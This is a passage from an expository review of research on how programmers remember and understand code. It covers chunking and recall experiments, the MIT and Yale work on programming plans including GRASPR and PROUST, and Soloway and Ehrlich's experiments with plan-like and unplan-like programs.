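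In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues used a more precise way of finding chunks than measuring pauses. Pauses vary a lot from one trial to the next, and a single cut-off for pause length cannot detect small chunks inside larger ones. The researchers had people recall the same items many times, and counted as a chunk any group that a person always recalled together, in any order. The items were 21 ALGOL W keywords, such as IF and WHILE, each on its own card. Eight experts, six intermediate students and eight beginners learned the words and then recited them 25 times, usually starting from a word the experimenter chose.

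| Words always recalled together | Experts (of 8) | Intermediates (of 6) | Beginners (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, FALSE | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| IF, THEN, ELSE | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| CASE, OF | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| FOR, STEP | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| WHILE, DO | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The beginners relied on ordinary memory tricks. Some grouped words by first letter or length, and others seem to have made up little stories, with sequences such as TRUE IS REAL THEN FALSE. The experts grouped the words by their use in programs, so their groupings were much more alike. The average distance between two experts was 0.52, against 0.81 between two beginners, on a scale where 1 means that two people had no groups in common. The intermediate students were nearer to the experts (0.61) than to one another (0.73), as one would expect if they were all learning the same associations.

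However, experts, intermediates and beginners did not differ reliably in how tightly they structured the words or in how many levels of nested chunks they used (2.26, 1.79 and 1.88 respectively). This goes against the common idea that experts simply have more chunks, or more deeply nested ones. Beginners can organise a list well, but their groups do not help them remember a program.

*A comparison of the organizational strategies of multilingual computer programmers* describes a similar 1988 study that gave 27 programmers 16 keywords from four languages, which they could sort by language or by concept. Sorting by concept helped the experts. Their associations were apparently not tied to a single language, which is what Shneiderman and Mayer's account of semantic knowledge would predict.

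Recall of keywords is poor evidence of how people store whole programs, though. IF, THEN and ELSE belong to the same kind of statement, so anyone who uses the language regularly will often have seen them together. A list of keywords also cannot contain a programming plan such as counting. So an expert who organised real programs entirely by plans could still have recited IF, THEN and ELSE together.

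Norcio and Kerst (1983), in *Human memory organization for computer programs*, examined where recall of whole programs breaks down. They had people study five FORTRAN programs and write them out from memory, and divided each program into segments according to the logic of its algorithm. If people remember a segment as one unit, they should usually recall most of it or lose most of it, so they should switch between correct and incorrect lines mainly at the borders between segments. Pennington reports that such switches were proportionally more common there, much as people's recall of a sentence tends to go wrong between phrases.

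Neither indentation nor documentation appeared to strengthen this pattern or improve recall. The result for documentation is a little surprising given Shneiderman and Mayer's experiment on comments, although the kind of documentation may matter. A more basic problem is that this measure, like Shneiderman and Mayer's brackets, can detect only chunks of neighbouring lines, because a switch happens between one statement and the next. To find a chunk such as lines 1 and 6 of the order-averaging program, a researcher would have to check whether people tend to recall or forget the two lines together.

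Pennington describes another experiment, by Schmidt, that separates the structure of code from its purpose. Programmers studied short programs made up of meaningful code, properly structured but meaningless code, or lines in random order. They recalled more of both kinds of structured code than of the random lines. They also spent longer on lines at the borders of control units, just as readers of stories slow down where a new episode begins. The reading times are useful because they don't depend on what people can reproduce afterwards.

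The result with meaningless code seems to support control units, because it suggests that a loop is easier to remember than loose lines even when it achieves nothing. However, readers may still recognise counting or adding up in a program with no overall purpose. Schmidt's *Effects of experience and comprehension on reading time and memory* (1986), which grew partly out of the same doctoral research, gives more weight to recognition. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, experienced programmers connected the related statements of a meaningful program faster than novices did because they could recognise algorithms.

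Pennington considers all this evidence ambiguous. For example, experts may remember the lines that open loops because they store loops as units, or because they pay attention to lines that indicate which plan the program is using. The two proposals predict much the same recall, since a loop in an ordinary program often does one recognisable job. Pennington's later experiment measured how quickly programmers recognised lines instead of testing recall.

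### How much of the advantage survives shuffling

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies on chess, music, programming, sport and other fields, and found that experts' advantage in recall usually shrinks but doesn't disappear when the material is random. Textbook accounts of expertise often say that it disappears. Experts did better than novices on random material in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data to measure the size of the effect, covering 903 people, the average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For programming alone it was 0.36, from six samples.

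These figures are probably too high, because small studies with weak results often go unpublished. When Sala and Gobet corrected for this, the overall correlation fell to 0.29, which is still reliably above zero. So although McKeithen and colleagues found no reliable difference with shuffled code, this is weak evidence that there was none, especially as only three of their experts saw the shuffled version.

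Sala and Gobet regard the advantage that experts keep on random material as support for chunking. Even a random chessboard contains a few familiar arrangements of pieces by chance, and a player who knows more arrangements will notice more of them. A schema for a whole chess opening doesn't help, because the random board doesn't preserve the opening. They conclude that experts rely partly on many small chunks, in addition to any larger structures.

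The argument works less well for programs than for chess. The chess experimenters move each piece separately, but the programming experimenters move whole lines and leave each one intact. An expert can take in `total = total + order` as a single item wherever it appears, which is how Shneiderman explained the small advantage in his first experiment. An expert can also infer from that line that the program adds something up, and that another line probably sets `total` to zero. A schema can therefore still help with a shuffled program, particularly when people have time to put the lines back in order. In four of the six programming samples they had at least two minutes, whereas Sala and Gobet say that chunking theory's predictions apply mainly to exposures of under ten seconds. In Adelson's experiment, also one of the six, the experts did reassemble the routines.

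Gobet and Oliver tested how well programs can be recalled using small chunks but no schemas. They used a computer model of memory that learns familiar sequences of symbols and holds at most four chunks at a time, and they switched off the part that forms schemas with slots. They trained a "novice" version on one FORTRAN program and an "expert" version on 88, then tested both versions' recall of new programs in working order and in four degrees of disorder, the most extreme of which shuffled every symbol.

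The expert version did better on scrambled programs, so familiarity with common sequences can produce an advantage even in a model that does not process the code's meaning. But the model did not reproduce the way people's performance differs between kinds of shuffling, and Gobet and Oliver conclude that a full explanation needs mechanisms that process meaning. They chose the figures of one and 88 programs arbitrarily, so the simulation shows that small chunks could produce an expert advantage, but not how much of the human advantage they explain.

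### Remembering, guessing and understanding

Nearly all the programs in these experiments had fewer than 100 statements, which Shneiderman classed as small. Many of the experts were also less expert than the word suggests. Programming has no rating scale like the one for chess, so researchers generally judged expertise by courses taken or years of experience. In one experiment that Gobet and Oliver review, by Bateson, Alexander and Murphy (1987), anyone who had taken more than three programming courses counted as an expert. Experiments with more experienced experts, such as Adelson's and McKeithen's, had only five to eight of them.

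There is some evidence for Shneiderman's claim that recall measures comprehension. Schmidt found that people who recalled more of a program also understood it better. Guerin and Matthews found the same when they asked people to summarise what the program was for and how it worked. But experience improves both recall and comprehension, so the two could rise together even if neither depended on the other. A reader might also understand that the order-averaging program reports the average order among active clients, yet get no marks under verbatim scoring because they can't write down a single line correctly.

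Vessey (1987) avoided this problem by asking programmers to study a program and then write one that produced the same output, whatever its wording. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, the experts still did better than the novices, but their knowledge varied greatly from person to person and did not seem to consist of standardised scripts. McKeithen's experts agreed much more closely, though the keyword task may have exaggerated their agreement, because ALGOL W itself determines which keywords go together.

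Programmers also have little reason to memorise code in their ordinary work. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, discuss Vicente and Wang's (1998) objection that theories of memory processes have difficulty explaining expert recall in fields where recall is a contrived task. Programming seems to be such a field. The ability to write out a program from memory would then be a by-product of skills that programmers practise for other reasons. Someone trying to memorise a program may also read it differently from someone trying to repair it.

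Experts also outperform novices on tasks that don't involve memorising code. In *Organization of programming knowledge of novices and experts*, Wiedenbeck (1986) had programmers make timed decisions about short, familiar pieces of FORTRAN. Experts were faster and more accurate, even though the code was typical of introductory textbooks. Both groups took longer to judge what a piece of code did than to judge its syntax, and the extra time was greater for novices. This supports the idea that experts recognise the function of familiar code with little effort, though it doesn't show how they group the lines of a longer program.

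The hardest problem for the recall method is that people may write down lines they do not remember. McKeithen and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who sees a BEGIN expects an END, and may assume it was there. The same could happen with larger patterns. Pennington mentions a proposal that experts store only the plan and, when recalling the program, write out one of the plan's usual versions. Someone who remembers that the order-averaging program counts clients could produce `count = 0` and `count = count + 1` without having stored either line. Such guessing is easier with a working program than with a shuffled one, so it may explain part of the difference that researchers attribute to larger chunks.

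A good guess still depends on stored knowledge, so guessing makes memory harder to measure but does not necessarily undermine theories of schemas. Because correct lines can be guessed, errors can be more informative, as when people falsely remembered seeing filing cabinets in an office. An expert who wrote `count = 0` for a program that started its count at 1 would probably be relying on a schema, whereas a correctly recalled `count = 0` could come from the schema or from memory of the program.

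## What a programming plan contains and how a reader recognises it

Errors in recall can reveal a schema only if somebody has already specified what the schema contains. Two groups of researchers tried to specify what programming schemas contain. The group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to build a machine that could understand programs, while the group at Yale wanted to find out what expert programmers know.

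The MIT work came first. Rich and Shrobe (1974), in *Understanding LISP Programs*, proposed a system that would relate a program's code, its comments and the programmer's intentions to a knowledge base of programming techniques. The system was meant to answer questions about simple programs and find bugs in them. The proposal grew into the Programmer's Apprentice, a long project whose researchers called the standard techniques clichés. Rich (1987), in *Inspection Methods in Programming*, regarded programming as one case of a general engineering practice, that of solving a problem by recognising a standard form in it.

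At Yale, Elliot Soloway and his colleagues combined this idea with psychologists' work on schemas. In *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich define plans as "stereotypic chunks of knowledge" and describe their approach as similar in spirit to the MIT work. They thought programmers often use plans without realising it, so asking people whether they had a particular plan would be of little use. Instead, they wrote down the plans they thought experts had and worked out how someone with those plans would behave.

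### Two plans written out

Soloway's group wrote plans as frames, Minsky's format for schemas. Détienne reproduces their frame for the counter variable plan. The right-hand column of the table shows how `count` fills the frame's slots in the order-averaging program.

| Slot | Content of the plan | In the order-averaging program |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Counts occurrences of an action | Counts the clients |
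| Initialisation | `Counter := 0` | Line 1 |
| Update | `Counter := Counter + 1` | Line 6 |
| Type | Integer | `count` is always a whole number |
| Context | Iteration | The loop in lines 5 to 9 |

A reader who knows this plan can predict one slot from another. After reading only `count = 0`, they can expect a later loop with a line that adds one to `count`. The frame for the running total loop plan is larger and has its own variables.

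| Slot | Content of the plan | In the order-averaging program |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Builds up a running total in a loop, and may also count the repetitions | Adds up the orders and counts the clients |
| Variables | Counter, running total, new value | `count`, `total`, `order` |
| Set-up | Initialise the variables | Lines 1, 2 and 4 |
| Action in the body | Read, count, total | Lines 9, 6 and 7 |

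The counter variable plan produces a result and stores it in a variable. The running total loop plan is a control-flow plan, which regulates how other plans produce and use their data. The skip guard is another control-flow plan, and it makes the computer skip a calculation when there is no valid data for it. *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations* (Soloway, 1986) puts a skip guard around the division in a program that averages numbers, so that the computer divides only if the count is above zero. The order-averaging program can divide by zero because it has no skip guard.

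### How plans are linked and combined

Soloway's group described two links between plans. One is specialisation, or the "a kind of" link, which connects a general plan to a more specific version. For example, there are three kinds of running total loop, which differ in what stops them. The loop in the order-averaging program stops when the new value is END. A loop that reads exactly 40 numbers would stop when its counter reached 40, and another might stop when the total passed some limit.

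The "use" link connects a plan to the smaller plans that make it up. For example, the running total loop plan uses a counter variable plan. The link also connects a general plan to a way of writing it in a particular language. In Pascal, for instance, a FOR loop is one way to write a running total loop that stops after a fixed number of items.

These links organise plans in memory. To write a program, a programmer also has to fit the plans together, and Soloway lists four ways to do this.

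- Abutment puts one plan after another. Line 12 finishes calculating the average before line 13 prints it.
- Nesting puts one plan inside another. If somebody added the missing skip guard, lines 12 and 13 would go inside it.
- Merging interleaves the lines of two or more plans. Counting the clients and summing the orders could each have a loop of their own, but the program goes through the orders only once, so the two plans share lines 4, 5 and 9.
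- Tailoring changes a plan that almost fits. Line 8 could be the update of an ordinary counter with a condition added, so that it counts only the clients who ordered nothing.

According to Soloway, merging plans causes the most trouble. His group analysed thousands of student programs, many of them answers to the Rainfall Problem, in which students write a program to average daily rainfall figures and reject negative ones. In one faulty answer, the student put the check for negative figures before the main loop instead of inside it, so the program checked only the first figure. The check and the loop were each sound, but the student had placed one after the other instead of merging them.

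Soloway's claim that novices who try to merge plans almost always do it wrongly may be too strong. *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is* (2015) reviews earlier studies, adds a new one, and concludes that the problem is not necessarily overwhelmingly difficult, since success rates vary and some groups have done reasonably well. Most of the bugs came from failing to handle invalid or missing input. Some students may have merged the input check badly, but others may have forgotten it, which is a different mistake.

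### Plans whose lines lie apart

The next table applies the Yale group's plans to the whole order-averaging program, with each line under the smallest plan it belongs to.

| Plan | What it achieves | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Counter variable (`count`) | Counts all clients | 1, 6 |
| Running total variable (`total`) | Sums the orders | 2, 7 |
| Guarded counter variable (`inactive`) | Counts clients who ordered nothing | 3, 8 |
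| Loop controlled by the new value | Fetches orders until END | 4, 5, 9 |
| Combining partial results | Finds the number of active clients | 10 |
| Calculation | Computes the averages | 11, 12 |
| Output | Prints one average | 13 |

The total plan takes line 2 from the opening sequence and line 7 from the loop, so its two lines are in different control units. Four lines that belong to three other plans come between them. The computer has to set `total` to zero once but add to it on every pass, so one line must be outside the loop and the other inside. *Plan-Based Delivery Composition in Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Introductory Computer Programming* (Krammer, van Merriënboer and Maaswinkel, 1994) defines a counting plan with the same separation, with one part before the loop and one within it.

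Détienne reports that several researchers say this scattering is part of why programs are hard to read, because it makes the parts of a plan hard to combine into one functional whole. Letovsky and Soloway (1986) called scattered plans delocalised. In the example, a reader working from the top has met the beginnings of three plans by the end of line 3 and must remember all three, because none is complete until line 6. In a long program, the second half of a plan may be several pages away, and nothing in the first half indicates where to look for it.

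### From a cue to a plan, and from the plan to other lines

To study how readers recognise plans, Détienne showed experienced programmers Pascal programs one instruction at a time. After each new instruction, they said what they had learned from it and what they now supposed about the program's other instructions and its functions. Détienne wrote their inferences as 269 rules of the form "if A, then B", which she classified as examples of 47 general rules. A general rule mentions only types of slot, such as a variable's name or its context, and each example gives those slots particular values.

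One rule starts from a variable's declaration. When programmers saw an integer variable called I, they inferred that it was a counter, and therefore that the program would contain a loop. Another rule starts from the instruction `I := 1`. Programmers again inferred a counter plan, and expected to find `I := I + 1` in the code they had not yet seen.

Programmers also inferred larger plans from smaller ones. After seeing a counter and a loop that runs while two values differ, they inferred a linear search, which goes through a list item by item until it finds a match. This plan then led them to expect the line that moves the counter to the next item. Détienne calls recognition bottom-up when the reader goes from the code to a plan, or from a small plan to a larger one that contains it. It is top-down when a plan already in mind leads the reader to expect its parts.

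Ruven Brooks, whose 1983 theory Détienne discusses, thought recognition was mostly top-down. He used the term "beacons" for details that typically indicate a particular operation. Comments can also provide cues. In an experiment by Norcio (1982), people had to supply a missing line. A comment just before a functional group of lines helped them when the missing line was the first in the group.

Détienne's results show that experienced programmers can infer a whole plan from one or two lines, and that their expectations match the slots in the Yale group's frames. But her participants had to offer a hypothesis after every instruction, which may have led them to make predictions they would not make in ordinary reading. She also coded their remarks in terms of schemas and slots, and a researcher with another theory might have coded them differently.

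Détienne also found signs of the same knowledge in two other experiments, which did not ask for predictions. Experts looked for errors in Pascal programs and later recalled the programs. Some wrote I as the name of a counter that the program called J. One wrote a "while" loop where the program had a "repeat" loop, and most readers had expected "while" at that point. Another recalled a separate subprogram for creating records in a stock-management program that had no such subprogram. Schemas with default values would produce such errors, although only one person made each of the last two.

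Strong expectations can also do harm. In an earlier study, Détienne noticed that experts had difficulty finding some errors because they were so sure of what a line would contain that they didn't check it. She suggests that this happens more often when people read their own programs.

### Checking that the plans fit together

Good plans can combine badly, so a reader needs to do more than recognise them. Détienne argues that readers also evaluate the plans for internal and external coherence. For internal coherence, they check whether the values in a plan's slots are allowed there. The `count` plan meets this test because its counter starts at zero and goes up by one inside a loop. For external coherence, they check whether the plans or their goals affect one another, and whether this limits how the programmer can write the plans.

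Krammer and colleagues give a rule that helps plans fit together. The program should increase a counter before processing the current item if the counter starts at 0, and after processing it if the counter starts at 1. In both cases, the counter holds the current item's number during processing, so any other plan that uses it there gets the right value. The missing skip guard is also a failure of external coherence, because the division depends on a count that can validly be zero.

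Soloway and Ehrlich tested whether programmers weigh one plan against another. In their program, a loop ran ten times, and each time it set a number N, made N positive if it was negative, and printed its square root. Programmers had to fill in the missing line that set N. The test for negative numbers makes sense only if N might be negative, which suggests that the program should read N from the user. A second version also set N to 0 before the loop, which suggests that the missing line should calculate N, for instance by adding 1 to it.

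Novices chose to read N significantly less often in the second version, while more advanced programmers generally chose to read it in both. The advanced programmers were faster than the novices to answer the first version but slower to answer the second. Soloway and Ehrlich concluded that only the advanced programmers noticed the conflict between the plans. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a single pair of programs.

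Experts often run part of a program in their heads to check how plans interact. Détienne and Soloway (1988) saw them do this with programs that followed the usual conventions and programs that broke them. They typically did it with programs that compute an average, perhaps because experts have learned that a counter in a loop often causes unexpected problems. When code had no helpful names, familiar structures or documentation, experts also traced it to work out what values the variables would take, and inferred its purpose from those values.

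### Programs that recognise plans

If plans are as definite as the frames suggest, a computer should be able to find them. The MIT researchers could not store examples of code and look for copies, because clichés often don't correspond to complete pieces of code, as Cyphers (1982) points out in *Programming Cliches and Cliche Extraction*. The project therefore used the Plan Calculus, a notation that represents a cliché as a set of operations connected by data flow and control flow, whatever the programming language.

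The most thorough test of this approach was GRASPR, a system that Wills built at MIT and described in *Automated Program Recognition by Graph Parsing* (1992). GRASPR turns a program into a graph whose nodes are operations and whose links show where each value goes. Its library of clichés is a grammar whose rules specify how larger clichés are made of smaller ones, much as English grammar specifies how sentences are made of phrases. GRASPR then searches the graph for every part that fits a rule.

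Representing a program as a graph of data flow solves much of the problem of scattered plans. Lines 2 and 7 of the order-averaging program would be neighbours in such a graph, because the value of `total` passes directly from one to the other. GRASPR could also find clichés that were surrounded by unfamiliar code or that shared some of their operations.

Wills tried GRASPR on two programs of 500 to 1,000 lines that other MIT researchers had written to simulate parallel computers. Most earlier systems had handled only tens of lines, and the largest program any of them had recognised was 300 lines long. GRASPR correctly identified the main algorithm of one simulator as a standard kind of simulation, in which all the simulated processors advance in step. It also produced a tree showing how smaller clichés made up the algorithm.

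But Wills had to edit both programs by hand before GRASPR could do this. Matching failed for several reasons, two of which show how a person's knowledge of plans differs from a list of exact patterns.

One reason was that programmers take shortcuts. The cliché for visiting every simulated processor begins by calculating how many processors there are. One of the simulators already had this number in a variable, so its programmer had left out the calculation, and GRASPR could not match the cliché until Wills put the calculation back. A person would probably have understood what the variable held from its name, `*number-nodes*`. GRASPR ignored variable names, which Détienne's programmers had used when they inferred that a variable was a counter partly because it was called `I`.

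The other reason was that some clichés vary too much for exact rules. On each round, the simulator tests whether it has finished, delivers messages and advances the processors. These three steps can come in any of six orders, but each order has a different graph and needs its own rule.

The search can also require a great deal of computation. The general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow in the worst case. In practice, the conditions attached to each cliché reduced the work. For one operation on a queue, GRASPR generated 372 candidate matches in the final step, of which only three met all the conditions. When GRASPR applied such conditions early instead of at the end, its run on one simulator took 86 seconds instead of 201. Wills did not claim that people recognise clichés by parsing graphs, so none of this is direct evidence about human readers.

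At Yale, Lewis Johnson and Soloway built PROUST, which analysed beginners' Pascal programs as a first step towards an automatic tutor. GRASPR worked from the code alone, but PROUST also had a description of the problem the student was trying to solve. It looked for the most likely way of connecting the problem's goals to plans, and the plans to lines of the program (Johnson and Soloway, *PROUST*, 1983). Its library included common bugs, and plans that no expert would use.

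In a program meant to average a list of numbers, one student wrote `New := New+1` where the program should have read the next number. In a correct program, that line would almost certainly update a counter. The bug-finding system PROUST inferred from the rest of the program that the student had meant the line to fetch the next input, and explained that this required a READ statement. *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors* (Johnson and Soloway, 1984) argues that a system cannot reliably work backwards from a program's faulty behaviour to its bugs, because beginners write such varied programs and usually make several mistakes at once.

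PROUST needed many alternative plans to deal with this variety, but each addition made it harder to determine which plan a student had used. One Rainfall program could fit two sets of goals, each with a different explanation of the bugs. In 1983, PROUST's library covered only the Rainfall Problem, though Johnson and Soloway were extending it. *Transparency Debugging with Explanations for Novice Programmers* (Smith and Webb, 1995) describes two general weaknesses of systems that analyse a program's text. Somebody has to specify each problem in a form the system can use, which gets harder as the problems become more complex. Such systems also sometimes treat correct code as an error because they don't recognise it.

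### What counts as one plan

In both projects, people had to choose which plans to put in the library without a rule for doing so. Wills, who calls her method informal, explains in *Flexible Control for Program Recognition* that she took clichés from textbooks, books on simulation, the two simulators and conversations with their programmers. She then tested GRASPR on the same two simulators, so unsurprisingly the library suited them. According to *Towards a Programmers Apprentice Again*, the MIT project demonstrated that routine software often consists of common clichés, though how often must depend on what researchers count as a cliché.

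It is just as hard to say where one plan stops and another starts. Line 8 of the order-averaging program could be a tailored counter variable plan, or part of a guarded counter variable plan, which Johnson and Soloway list as a separate plan. Krammer and colleagues describe several plans for drawing a square, including one that goes forward and turns left and another that goes backward and turns right. Someone else might call these a single plan with a slot for the direction. Détienne's figures of 269 and 47 also depend on how general she chose to make the rules. Without an agreed way of counting plans, it means little to say that an expert has a thousand of them, or more than a novice.

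Researchers can test a particular plan without knowing how many others there are, provided that they write out its slots beforehand. Otherwise they could invent a plan to fit any group of lines after seeing the results, which was the trouble with Miller's chunks. The counter variable plan predicts which line a reader will expect after `I := 1` and which mistakes people will make when they recall a counter, and both predictions could have turned out false.

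A list of plans would still need some independent basis. Wills used a partial criterion, including a specialised version of a cliché only if it was common. Researchers could apply the same test to a large collection of programs by counting how often each pattern occurs, but they would still need experiments with readers to establish which of the common patterns people store as single plans.

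## Rules of discourse and the experiments on unconventional programs

Shuffling a program's lines destroys almost everything a reader could rely on, so it can't show whether readers rely on plans in particular. Soloway's group at Yale instead took short programs that used plans in the ordinary way, which they called plan-like, and rewrote them into unplan-like versions that used a plan in a way experienced programmers would not expect. The rewritten programs still ran, and most still produced the same results. If experts understand code by recognising plans, unplan-like programs should give them much more trouble than plan-like ones. Novices have few plans to recognise, so they should do about equally well on both.

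In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts have two kinds of knowledge, plans and rules of discourse. The rules are conventions for combining plans in a program. In *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming* (1992), Davies explains that they are meant to resemble the unspoken rules of conversation. Soloway and Ehrlich also equated them with the style rules that Kernighan and Plauger had collected from programming practice in the 1970s.

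### The rules

| Rule of discourse | A program that breaks it |
|---|---|
| A variable's name should reflect what the variable does | A variable called `max` ends up holding the smallest number |
| A program should not contain code that it will not use | The program tests for negative numbers that can never occur |
| A variable that gets its first value from an assignment should get its later values from assignments too | The program sets a number to 0, then replaces the 0 with a number that the user types |
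| Code should not do two jobs at once in a way that isn't obvious | A count starts at −1 to cancel an error later in the program |
| IF is for a statement that runs only once, WHILE for one that may need to run repeatedly | WHILE introduces a statement that can never run more than once |

An assignment is a statement that stores a value under a name. The third rule makes more sense in Pascal, the language used in the experiments, where reading a number from the user requires a different kind of statement.

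The second rule shows most clearly why Soloway and Ehrlich thought of programs as communication. In an early version of the rule, from 1982, they argued that a programmer who includes a test for negative numbers is telling the reader that negative numbers might occur. If none can occur, the test does no harm when the program runs, but it misleads the reader.

Their example for the last rule is a program that reads five prison sentences and reduces any sentence above 99 to 99. The plan-like version does this with an IF. The unplan-like version uses a WHILE that repeats the reduction as long as the sentence is above 99. The first reduction brings the sentence to 99, which ends the loop, so both versions give the same result. But a reader who sees WHILE will look for something that repeats. PROUST, the Yale group's bug-finding system, classed a WHILE in place of an IF inside another loop as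 a bug and attributed it to confusion about how nested loops work. The tutoring project would therefore have counted this use of WHILE as a beginner's mistake, although the experiments treated it as an unusual choice by a competent programmer.

The Yale researchers used textbooks, articles on good style and their own experience of teaching Pascal to decide which programs were typical. This was a reasonable start, but it didn't measure what programmers usually write.

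### A variable called `max` that holds a minimum

The following pair is adapted from Davies, who based his materials on Soloway and Ehrlich's. Each program reads ten numbers and prints one.

```
Plan-like                        Unplan-like

max = 0                          max = 999999
repeat 10 times:                 repeat 10 times:
    num = read()                     num = read()
    if num > max: max = num          if num < max: max = num
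print max                        print max
```

Suppose the smallest of the ten numbers is 3 and the largest is 80. The plan-like program replaces `max` whenever it reads a larger number, so it prints 80. The unplan-like program replaces `max` whenever it reads a smaller number, so it prints 3. This second program correctly finds the smallest number, and its only fault is the variable name `max`.

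Suppose an experimenter erases the comparison sign from both programs and asks a reader to supply it. A reader who trusts the name `max` will write `>` both times. This is correct in the plan-like program, but in the unplan-like program `max` starts at 999999, so inputs of ordinary size never replace it and the program prints 999999. The reader could infer the right sign from the starting value, since starting at 999999 makes sense only in a search for a minimum, but would have to doubt the name to do so.

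Plan-like does not mean correct. If all ten numbers are negative, the plan-like program prints 0, which isn't one of them.

Soloway and Ehrlich used a similar pair of programs in which a variable called `LeastLetter` should hold the letter nearest the start of the alphabet. In one of the programs, it ends up holding the letter nearest the end. Davies reproduces the pair, but in his caption he identifies the wrong program as the one that breaks the rule.

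### The averaging experiment of 1983

In *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983) tested the rule that a piece of code should not serve two purposes in a way that isn't obvious. Their two programs average the numbers a user enters, and stop when the user enters 99999 to mark the end of the list.

```
Plan-like                        Unplan-like

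sum = 0                          sum = -99999
count = 0                        count = -1
repeat:                          repeat:
    num = read()                     num = read()
    if num is not 99999:             sum = sum + num
        sum = sum + num              count = count + 1
        count = count + 1        until num is 99999
until num is 99999               average = sum / count
average = sum / count            print average
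print average
```

The plan-like program checks each number and leaves the final 99999 out of the sum and the count. The unplan-like program has no such check, so it includes 99999 in both. It corrects for this by starting the sum at −99999 and the count at −1. If the user enters 10, 20 and 99999, the sum is −99999 + 10 + 20 + 99999 = 30 and the count is −1 + 3 = 2, which gives the correct average of 15.

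The experimenters erased the line that sets `count` and asked advanced programmers, who had finished at least two semesters of programming, to write the line that most reasonably completed the program. They did not tell them what the program was for. Half of the programmers saw the plan-like version and half saw the unplan-like one. For the plan-like program, 37 of 47 people correctly wrote `count = 0`. For the unplan-like program, only three of 44 wrote the correct line, `count = -1`. (One sentence of the paper reverses this result, but the counts in its table agree with its statistical test.) If the unplan-like count starts at 0, the program runs without an error message but gives an average of 10 instead of 15.

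Soloway and colleagues also found that correct answers took an average of 3.98 minutes for the unplan-like program, against 2.26 for the plan-like one. They took this as evidence that programmers need more time to understand unplan-like code correctly, but the 3.98-minute average comes from only three people. The times of the 41 people who got the unplan-like program wrong may be more informative. They averaged 2.42 minutes, hardly longer than correct answers took for the plan-like program, so many of these people may not have noticed anything unusual.

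The usual measures of program complexity would not have predicted this. The unplan-like program has fewer lines, less nesting and a lower score on Halstead's measure, which is calculated from the numbers of operators and operands. In later work with Black, which Davies describes, Soloway and Ehrlich admitted that they could not quantify how unplan-like a program was. They thought their analysis was more useful for locating the part of a program that would cause trouble.

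The experiment can't show that knowledge of plans caused the difficulty. To work out that `count` should start at −1, a reader has to notice that the program counts the end marker, which would be hard for anybody. Without novices for comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of breaking an expert's expectations from the effect of a harder problem.

### Novices and advanced programmers

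In the first of their 1984 experiments, Soloway and Ehrlich gave novice and advanced student programmers several plan-like and unplan-like programs, each with a missing line, without explaining what the programs were for. According to Davies, the advanced programmers filled in 61 per cent of the blanks correctly and the novices 48 per cent. People completed the plan-like programs correctly more often than the unplan-like ones.

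The important result is that the advanced programmers did significantly better than the novices on plan-like programs but no better on unplan-like ones. If everyone completed equal numbers of each, an overall lead of 13 percentage points means that the advanced programmers led by about 26 points on the plan-like programs. Unconventional code therefore reduced their performance more than the novices', though it did not put them behind. The pattern resembles the chess experiment, where a master lost his advantage when the pieces stood on random squares, but it is more specific because nearly all of an unplan-like program is ordinary working code.

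The experts' lead can also disappear because the unplan-like programs are too difficult. If hardly anyone could complete them, both groups would score close to zero, whatever the experts knew. Détienne reproduces the averaging pair from the 1984 paper, and 93 per cent of advanced programmers had failed the unplan-like program in that pair the year before, so novices could not have done much worse.

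The kind of mistake people made is better evidence. Détienne reports that experts tended to give the plan-like answer even when the program was unplan-like, as the theory predicts. Difficulty alone would not explain why they favoured that particular wrong answer. In their 1982 fill-in tests, Soloway and Ehrlich observed that advanced programmers' answers were fairly consistent, as shared expectations would make them, while novices' answers typically varied a good deal from person to person. If 0 were simply the natural guess for a count's starting value, even for someone who knows very little, novices might have been expected to agree more.

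Not every broken convention misleads experts, though. The 1984 materials included a square-root program that Soloway and Ehrlich had used in 1982. In the earlier study, its conflicting plans changed the novices' answers but only slowed the advanced programmers, who treated the test for negative numbers as a better clue than the convention about assignments. Soloway and Ehrlich suggested that this was because protecting a program from bad input usually matters more to whether it runs correctly. That is plausible, but the theory needs a general account of which convention experts follow when two conflict, because without one it can accommodate both experts who follow a convention and experts who override it.

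### Professional programmers' recall

In the second 1984 experiment, Soloway and Ehrlich asked professional programmers to recall programs word for word. Half of the programs were plan-like and half unplan-like. The two versions of a program differed only in a couple of "critical" lines, such as those that set the starting values in the averaging program. The programmers saw each program three times. After the first viewing they wrote down as much as they could, and after the second and third they could add to or correct what they had written.

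Soloway and Ehrlich drew their prediction from research on word lists, which found that people tend to recall the most typical members of a category first. If experts store a program under its plans, lines typical of a plan should come to mind earlier than lines that fit no plan. As predicted, the programmers recalled more of the critical lines from plan-like programs, and recalled them in earlier trials.

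Guessing, the main weakness of recall tests, could produce the same results. Someone who guesses `count = 0` is right about the plan-like averaging program but wrong about the unplan-like one, and needs another viewing to see that its count started at −1. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that experts have plans than that they stored this program in memory plan by plan. It also included no novices, so it cannot show that the effect depends on expertise.

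The fill-in test is similarly limited because each question covers one line. Someone may know that counts start at 0 and still remember the program as a setup block followed by a loop.

### Separating plans from conventions

The label "unplan-like" covers several different changes. In the `max` pair, only the name is misleading, and it might mislead anyone who knows the English word "maximum", whether or not they have a plan for finding one. In the averaging pair, the names are accurate, but the starting values differ from those of the usual plans, and the program lacks the usual check on its input. A score that combines such pairs can't show whether readers relied on the name, the plan or the convention.

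Davies tried to separate plans from rules of discourse. He gave 45 people programs with missing lines and asked them to rank three fragments by how well each would complete the program. Fifteen were novices with about two months of Pascal, 15 had completed a nine-month course, and 15 were experts who taught Pascal or worked as programmers. In one set of programs, one fragment followed a plan and the other two violated it. In the other set, one fragment followed a rule of discourse and the other two violated it.

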